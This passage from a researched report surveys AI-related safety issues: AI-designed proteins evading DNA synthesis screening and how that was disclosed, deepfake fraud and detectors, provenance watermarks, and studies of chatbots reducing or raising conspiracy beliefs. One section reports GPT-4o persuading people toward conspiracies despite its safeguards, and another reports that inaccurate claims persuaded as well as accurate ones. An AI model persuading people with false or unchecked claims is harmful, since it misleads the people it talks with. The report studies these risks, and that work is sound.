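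Some of the same researchers partly got around this by testing harmless proteins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned such proteins, made them and measured whether they still worked. Often the predicted shape was close to the original, but the protein had lost its activity. The researchers concluded that current tools cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it both keeps working and escapes the screening software. Checking the designs also took considerable time, skill and money, which an attacker would also need. Harmless proteins may not behave exactly like toxins, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the 97% is a cautious estimate of the protection.

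In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a harder test of four updated tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 of the altered sequences into short pieces, which give the software less to compare, and added 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

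The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on some of the shorter pieces, on a scale where 1 means no errors and 0 is no better than chance. A supplier's protection therefore depends partly on which software it buys. The researchers used only sequences that at least three of the tools had already caught at full length, so the test provides little information about the 3% that got through before.

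Wittmann and colleagues expect checks based on resemblance to known threats to become less effective as design tools improve. The alternative is software that predicts what a protein does, which would probably rely on AI too. Early versions exist, but none is ready for use on real orders. It is unclear whether a short piece of DNA contains enough information for such a prediction, so the software may also need to use information about the rest of the order and the customer.

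### Publishing without giving the method away

Horvitz and Wittmann handled their discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They first told a few trusted people, including biosecurity staff at the White House, one of whom called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Then they formed an emergency response team modelled on those in cybersecurity. After working on the problem for about ten months, they told the whole industry consortium around July 2024 and provided the fix at the same time.

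Few organisations had to act, because once a supplier updates its screening software, the new version checks every customer's orders. The software's makers also took part in the study, so they worked on the fix as they learned of the problem. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, the open-source maintainers had to check reports from outsiders and fix the problems themselves.

Publication took much longer. The Paraphrase team's full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the discovery, whereas Anthropic usually publishes the details of a software flaw within 90 days. Wittmann said the team spent most of that time deciding what to include. Some experts told them never to share such information because the consequences of misuse could be so severe, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. A preliminary version in December 2024 left out a great deal. When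 the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the missing details.

The team published most of the paper openly and put the riskiest material under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would help someone who could already use the open tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described three tiers of restricted material: the altered sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the computer code. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation of why they lack one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, so that they can object.

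The restrictions on the Paraphrase data have no end date, whereas software researchers eventually publish nearly everything. There is a good reason for the difference, since a list of sequences that escaped the software would remain useful against any supplier that hadn't updated it or didn't screen at all. But outsiders can fully check the detection rates only if IBBIS lets them see the data, and IBBIS has a stake in the work because Alexanian is one of the paper's authors. At least Microsoft doesn't control access. IBBIS now also handles requests for the data from the July 2026 study.

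### How large the threat is

Diggans says that in ten years Twist has referred fewer than five orders to the police or other authorities, and that the number of people really trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". This is useful evidence because he sees the orders. But a competent criminal would avoid a supplier known for careful screening, and the count omits any order that the software fails to flag.

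AI might also enable more people to do harm by teaching them laboratory work. The best test of this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from its genetic code. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

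The models did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the core of the workflow, which was the main measure. About 5% of the people with AI completed it, compared with about 7% of the control group. Only nine people succeeded in all, and a trial with so few successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The result rules out the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit, or a larger one for people who already have some training.

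Models have improved since then, and no comparable trial with models from 2026 appears to be public. Newer evidence is mostly written benchmarks, such as those in the Singapore Consensus. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help novices.

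The trial and the Paraphrase Project concern different obstacles. A chatbot might help with laboratory skills, and a design tool might help get a dangerous order past a supplier, but an attacker would have to overcome both obstacles and would also need materials and a way to spread the result. According to Ticong, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy worries more about secret state programmes. Screening would do little against those, because a government can make its own DNA.

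### Suppliers that don't screen

Some suppliers don't screen orders at all. The consortium's companies screen voluntarily, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the practice as uneven across the industry. A supplier that doesn't screen saves money and serves its customers faster. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no supplier inspects the order. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), US policy since 2023 has encouraged the makers of these machines to check their buyers instead.

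Legal duties differ by country. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. The US relies mainly on conditions attached to federal research funding. A 2024 framework would let federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, though Diggans said in October 2025 that the government was rewriting it. Such a rule does not bind customers without federal grants, or foreign suppliers that do not sell to American researchers.

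The update also addressed only the design tools of 2023. When the paper came out, Diggans pointed out that these were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the test every six months. Regular testing would suit the problem better than a single fix, but it would need funding.

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants protections built into the design tools. Wittmann is sceptical, because a model that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one, and nothing in the protein marks it as bad. He would rather add checks on customers and other parts of the supply chain. His argument is strongest for the tools people can already download.

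### Detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines

If prevention fails, AI could still help limit the damage. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news reports for signs of disease, sent an alert about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. ProMED, a mailing list edited by human experts, published a more detailed warning about half an hour later. HealthMap had rated the event as only moderately serious, and its half-hour lead made no difference to the pandemic.

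Protein design has produced more tangible results. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have designed proteins that attach to influenza viruses or to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Such proteins could be used as treatments or in tests, where they would capture the virus in a sample so it can be detected. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington scientists had designed by computer, using methods that predate today's generative AI.

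But design is rarely the slowest step. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after eleven months of trials and manufacturing preparation. A perfect design tool would have saved at most two days. AI could matter more for diseases such as HIV, where decades of work have not produced a vaccine and scientists still don't know what a successful design would look like.

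## Deepfakes and scam calls: detectors, labels and warnings

Unlike a DNA order, which a supplier sees before anyone can misuse it, a cloned voice goes straight to the person it is meant to deceive, who has to judge it on the spot, often under pressure.

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the financial officer and several colleagues. The Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the footage from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Checking with head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

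### What AI-enabled fraud costs

Fraud statistics seldom record whether the criminal used AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is an exception. Earlier reports did not count AI separately, so there is not yet enough data to show a trend.

| Reported losses, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
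|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Business email compromise means posing as a manager or supplier to get a payment, as in the Arup case. The romance category includes "distress" calls, in which a criminal imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress calls that used cloned voices, less than 1% of the AI total. Most of the losses came from investment fraud, where AI writes the messages and fakes celebrity endorsements, so a detector on the phone line would not have stopped them. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) mentions recent fake videos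 of the governor of the Bank of Italy as an example of this kind of fraud.

The $893 million is the amount that victims connected with AI, and the true figure could be much higher. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise that AI was involved, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that much fraud goes unreported. But the count covers any complaint with "AI-related information", so it may include schemes in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake AI trading program. The FBI published the report on 6 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so figures for 2026 should follow in spring 2027.

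### Detectors inside and outside the laboratory

A voice detector cuts a recording into pieces of a few seconds and turns each into numbers, often a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. A neural network trained on thousands of labelled real and synthetic recordings gives each piece a score. Synthetic speech may contain faint distortions or have an unnaturally even pitch. Video detectors look for similar traces, such as lips out of step with the sound or a face that changes slightly between frames. The user sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but produces more false positives.

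Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Many detectors have an AUC close to 1 on the academic collections they were developed with. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them instead on material whose authenticity people had doubted. The test set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, most of it sent in by social media users or by users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by about half, and none scored above 0.58.

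Commercial detectors did better. The best one classified 82% of images correctly, and according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) none reached 90% on any of the material. Chandra and colleagues think 90% should be achievable, because their trained labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten.

The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, since people mostly sent in items they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio results somewhat favour commercial detectors, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors called it fake.

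Outdated training explains part of the failure. Chandra and colleagues retrained three open-source image detectors on 60% of their images, and the detectors reached 61% to 69% accuracy on the rest. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of them to 81% by choosing better training settings, which made a simple free tool as accurate as the best commercial one. But detectors have to be retrained whenever new generators appear. In *DF26* (2026), most detectors did worse on videos from seven recent generators than on an older set.

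Detectors can also learn quirks of their training data. If the fakes happen to start with a shorter silence than the real recordings, a network can score well by measuring silence, but this shortcut fails on other material. Telephone calls make detection harder because the line compresses the sound and a criminal may play the fake through a loudspeaker. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) therefore argues that detectors for telephone banking must train on fakes played or fed into real calls, and it describes making such recordings with two ordinary smartphones.

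Image detectors also do worse on poor-quality pictures. *LOGER* (2026) reports that four published detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.74 on deliberately degraded pictures from a 2026 competition. The general chatbots GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.43 and 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Newer chatbots may do better, but these two were not a reliable way to check whether a degraded picture was real.

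Companies that sell detectors report much better numbers. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by the seller, gives its product an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, a standard academic collection. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector misses 0.14% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.14% of real recordings. But the collection is public, and detectors tuned on earlier ASVspoof collections did up to ten times worse on recordings found online, according to *SENTRY* (2026). The ranking in the paper's title comes from Podonos, a leaderboard that keeps its answers secret so that sellers can't train on them. It has grown from eight systems in May 2026 to 28 systems, including 18 commercial ones. The leaderboard compares products more fairly, but it can't show how well any of them works on a particular bank's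 phone lines.

### When most alarms are false

Because fakes are rare, most alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of a bank's phone line. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real calls. In a million calls, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag 49,950 real calls. Fewer than 2% of its 50,900 alarms would be correct. If staff spent five minutes on each false alarm, they would need more than 4,000 working hours to find the 950 fakes.

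| Detector and calls checked | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% false positives, all calls | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 95% caught, 1% false positives, all calls | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 99.86% caught, 0.14% false positives, all calls | 999 | 1,399 | 42% |
| 95% caught, 5% false positives, 20,000 risky calls | 950 | 950 | 50% |

The third row uses Neural Defend's laboratory figure. Even if that figure held on real calls, more than half of the alarms would be false. In the last row, the bank checks only calls followed by a large payment to a new account, and all 1,000 fakes are assumed to be among them. The mediocre detector then does better than the excellent one, because 1 in 20 of the checked calls is fake. In practice, some fakes would fall outside this group and go undetected.

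A synthetic-voice detector is most useful to a bank when combined with the size of the payment, the age of the receiving account and the customer's usual behaviour. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove fraud, because some people who have lost their voice speak through software that generates one. Many scammers also use their own voices, which the detector would not flag.

### Marking where a file came from

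A detector infers where a recording came from, whereas provenance marks record the origin when someone makes the file. The main standard for these marks comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose marks appear to the public as Content Credentials.

A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes a short record of how and when it made the file and what it changed. It also computes a hash of the picture, then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use software to recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's public certificate. A match shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because someone could photograph a staged event or a screen.

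Signed data is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many websites have stripped it from uploads. A missing signature therefore doesn't show whether a picture is fake.

Hidden watermarks survive more handling because they are part of the content. For images, Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another trained to find them, even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. For text, it uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words as the model writes. One word isn't enough to detect the watermark, but over a few hundred words the pattern becomes unlikely to occur in human writing. Translation or thorough rewriting removes most of the pattern.

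A SynthID detector finds only SynthID marks, so a file without one may still come from another AI generator. Criminals can also run an open-weight model and delete the code that adds a mark. Marks therefore identify the output of cooperative companies fairly well but are little help against a determined forger.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form that lets others detect it as artificial. Deployers, the businesses and professionals who use such systems, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

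Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December to add marks in systems that were already on the market. The marking duty is now fully in force, but it is too early to judge compliance. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Private individuals and content made before August are exempt.

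The law requires marks to be robust only "as far as technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, describes suitable methods. The code is voluntary. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that choose another method must show that it works. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Google signed but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

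TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, using creators' statements, detectors and marks. That number shows how widely labels are used, but not how many fakes went unlabelled. Fraudsters won't label their videos, so the law helps against them mainly when they use a commercial generator that marks its output and a platform or phone company checks for the mark.

### Warnings during the call and delays afterwards

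A third group of tools looks for signs of fraud in the conversation, regardless of where the voice came from. Google's Scam Detection, which launched on Pixel phones in November 2024, runs a small language model on the phone to analyze what the caller says. If a supposed bank employee urgently asks for a transfer, the phone vibrates and shows a warning. The feature is off by default for privacy reasons, and Google says the audio never leaves the device. It works equally well against human scammers and cloned voices, an advantage over deepfake detectors. But it doesn't protect people who never turn it on, who may include many of those most at risk.

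Google does not appear to have published how many scam calls the tool misses or how many honest callers it flags. It commissioned a YouGov survey in 2025, in which Android users were more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the past week. The survey covered texts rather than calls and relied on what people noticed and remembered.

A simpler Android feature, tested with British banks including Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, shows a warning when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google says this led thousands of people in Britain to end such calls, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how many would otherwise have lost money. A false alarm delays a customer by only 30 seconds, so a pause after each of the 49,950 false alarms in the example above would add up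 to about 416 hours of waiting.

Banks can also check the payment itself. Mastercard sells British banks a system that scores each transfer for fraud risk in real time, partly by tracing how money has moved through accounts that criminals control. In 2023 TSB, which uses the system, estimated that nearly £100 million a year would be saved if every British bank matched its results. That figure is a projection by a customer and its supplier. Anthropic also says that a bank in Project Glasswing used its model to help stop a fraudulent wire transfer. Neither claim includes the number of legitimate payments that such systems delay.

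Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 more hours to investigate. The delay gives the customer time to talk to someone other than the scammer, which helps whether or not the scam used AI. Through Operation Level Up, FBI agents simply contact people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency schemes. The FBI estimates that this has saved victims more than $500 million since 2024, which is more than half of all the AI-related losses reported for 2025. Taiwan intervenes earlier, with rules that hold platforms responsible for scam advertisements.

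Some telecoms firms use AI to waste scammers' time. In November 2024 the British operator O2 introduced Daisy, an AI grandmother who talks at length about her family and her knitting. Software turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. O2 put Daisy's numbers on lists that scammers use, and reported keeping some scammers on the line for up to 40 minutes. Occupying one scammer for an eight-hour day would take 12 calls of that length, and O2 has not shown that Daisy reduced the number of scam calls its customers received. Once scammers automate their own calls, long conversations with Daisy will take up very little of their time or money.

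The information such bots collect may be more useful. Siadati and colleagues (2025) ran a language model that exchanged messages with real scammers for five months. In about a third of more than 2,600 conversations, the scammers gave away sensitive details, including the bank accounts they used to receive money. A bank that learns of such an account can block later victims' payments to it, though the study did not measure how much money the information saved. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia works with the start-up Apate.ai, whose bots collect this kind of information from scam calls.

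### Real recordings dismissed as fake

The liar's dividend, the chance to pass off a real recording as fake, has come up in court. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving system were genuine, arguing that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument because it would let any public figure disown what they had said.

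In a 2024 paper, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Politicians who did this got more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. The denials raised support when people read about the scandal but had little effect when they saw it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake videos were rare, so video may now be less effective against such denials.

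Warnings about deepfakes can do damage too. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in two survey experiments that general warnings didn't help people pick out fake political videos but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. In a British experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), a deepfake of Barack Obama left many viewers uncertain rather than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less.

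Something similar seems to have happened with voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a new listening test with an earlier one. Listeners recognised fake recordings about as often as before (71.2% of the time, compared with 72.9%), but they recognised genuine recordings as genuine only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. The comparison can't prove that publicity about deepfakes caused the change, and it is weak evidence about calls from relatives, whose voices people know.

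A warning does less harm if it tells people what to do rather than to be suspicious. They can hang up and dial the bank's usual number, or agree on a family password, without having to judge whether a voice is real. For public recordings, the signed data of the C2PA standard offers a similar check. A news organisation that signs its footage can later prove that nobody has altered it, which makes it harder to falsely claim the footage is fake. The standard doesn't help with a genuine video that a passer-by recorded on an older phone that can't sign its recordings.

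## DebunkBot: talking people out of false beliefs

Warnings and labels do little to change the mind of someone who already believes a false story. Psychologists long doubted that facts would help either, especially with conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful groups. A believer can take missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, and many researchers thought such beliefs met psychological needs that arguments could not address.

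Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had not been good enough. A general leaflet about the moon landings doesn't address the particular photograph that convinced a reader, and hardly anyone knows enough to answer every such point on the spot. A language model comes closer, so the researchers built DebunkBot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and published the results in *Science*.

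### The experiment

The participants, American adults recruited online, described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed each account into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). DebunkBot then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and the participant rated the statement again.

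The researchers give an example in a magazine article about the study, *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*. People who think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were staged often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot confirms this, then adds that jet fuel burns hot enough to cut steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.

A randomly chosen control group of believers talked with the model about something unrelated. This control was needed because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Among those who discussed their own theory, belief fell by about 20%, so a rating of 80 would drop to about 64. About a quarter of them no longer believed the theory. The drop lasted at least two months, and their belief in theories they had not discussed also fell.

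A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The sample was only 128 claims, so the actual rate of false claims could still be about 2%. In a later version of the experiment, the AI made an average of 26 claims per conversation. At a 2% rate, about 40% of such conversations would contain at least one false claim.

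Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* warned *Science* readers about the study in 2026. The published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in the study's public archive, *Data from*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and they still show a 20% fall in belief that persisted over two months.

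An experiment by other researchers is more reassuring than a recount by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Other beliefs and fresh events

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test the method on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Belief fell substantially compared with two control groups, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that tailored conversations also reduce false beliefs about stolen elections.

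Several of the original researchers took part in both projects. A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany found that the method also works on conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the chatbot on theories about events only days old. They recruited 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom suspected a plot. Talking to the chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about seven points on the 100-point scale, compared with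 having an unrelated chat.

Some participants instead read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items about the event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot was roughly five to seven times as effective. But the fact sheet moved people by only about one point, so a small change in that figure would change the ratio a great deal. The gap of about six points between chatbot and fact sheet is a more reliable comparison.

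Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model relied less on evidence. It more often told people that missing information isn't evidence of a plot, and it asked what would change their minds. Trust in the official explanation did not rise, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet.

The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had a lasting effect on how people judged the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found a second gunman on one of his properties. People who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would be hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the groups did not differ in a similar follow-up about an attack on a church in Michigan, though the chatbot group scored about three points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. These results are mixed, so it is too early to say that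 one conversation protects people against the next theory.

### Facts, tone or trust in a machine

People might respond to DebunkBot's evidence, to its patient and friendly tone, or to the idea that a machine has no agenda. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
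|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved its replies | 1 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
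| Conversation about something unrelated | 2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard one. When told to avoid evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims' families. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the standard version's effect. So although it shows that friendliness, length and apparent neutrality aren't essential, each may still contribute something.

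Another model rated the persuasion strategies in the AI's opening messages. Belief fell further when these messages contained more evidence and cited more sources, while rapport, stories and empathy made no measurable difference. According to PsyPost, a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz similarly found that going through a theory's specific dates and numbers works better than urging people to be sceptical in general.

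Trust in AI plays a smaller part. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, led some participants to believe they were talking to a human expert, and the effect was about the same. In three pooled experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about two points for each step on a seven-step scale, but those with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points. Ballot and colleagues go further and conclude that their chatbots worked despite being perceived as AI.

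Facts and trust are harder to separate than these experiments suggest. Hardly anyone checks the strength of hot steel during an eight-minute chat, so a participant who accepts the figure is trusting its source. Boissin's result means that people trust a well-informed human about as much as an AI.

The method also worked on people who might be expected to resist it. Belief fell by eight points on average among those who said their theory was very important to their worldview, and by about seven points in the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the theory. The effect was smaller for people who had found earlier counterarguments weak and larger for people who scored high on open-mindedness. But all participants had signed up for online surveys, which the most committed believers may not do.

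### Using the method to raise false belief

The same method can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues recruited about 2,700 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The standard version had nearly the same effect, so OpenAI's safeguards gave little protection. Participants liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy.

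Two results were more encouraging. A second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims, undid the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory.

### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

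The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and were paid to research them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
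|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

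Speed accounts for most of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers 6.6 pence more. That ratio of more than three to one is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is much more certain. Giving away part of a bonus is also easier than giving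 from one's own bank account.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The humans' effect had disappeared, and so had both effects on donations. DebunkBot's effect was still present after two months, but nobody has measured it after ten, so it is unclear whether corrected beliefs last longer than changed opinions.

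### Whether truth has an advantage

Longer conversations plausibly favour true claims, because someone defending a true claim has more evidence to draw on, and a listener who can ask questions should eventually find the flaw in a false one. DebunkBot's reliance on evidence seems to fit this argument.

However, Costello's experiments show only that the model needs to make factual claims, not that the claims have to be true. Hackenburg's team ran an automated fact-check on messages from 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

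Listeners also noticed little of the inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The evidence on length doesn't support the argument either. One tailored message from the AI had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the chance to ask questions adds little. Hackenburg's participants had a median of six exchanges with their partner, evidently too few to expose false claims.

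The experiment with accurate-only instructions shows that truth has an advantage when the AI has to stick to it. We can roughly estimate its size from Hackenburg's figures. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the whole loss came from the missing claims, and persuasion rises with the logarithm of their number, then each unit of the logarithm adds 4.2 / ln(37/12), or about 3.7 points. If a true case has 40 accurate claims behind it and a false one only 10, the true side leads by 3.7 × ln 4, or about 5 points. If the false side can invent 30 more claims that sound just as good, the lead disappears.

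So the advantage depends on who runs the model, because a debunking service can hold its chatbot to accurate claims, while a propagandist has no reason to. An accurate model can also mislead by leaving things out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Reaching people who haven't asked

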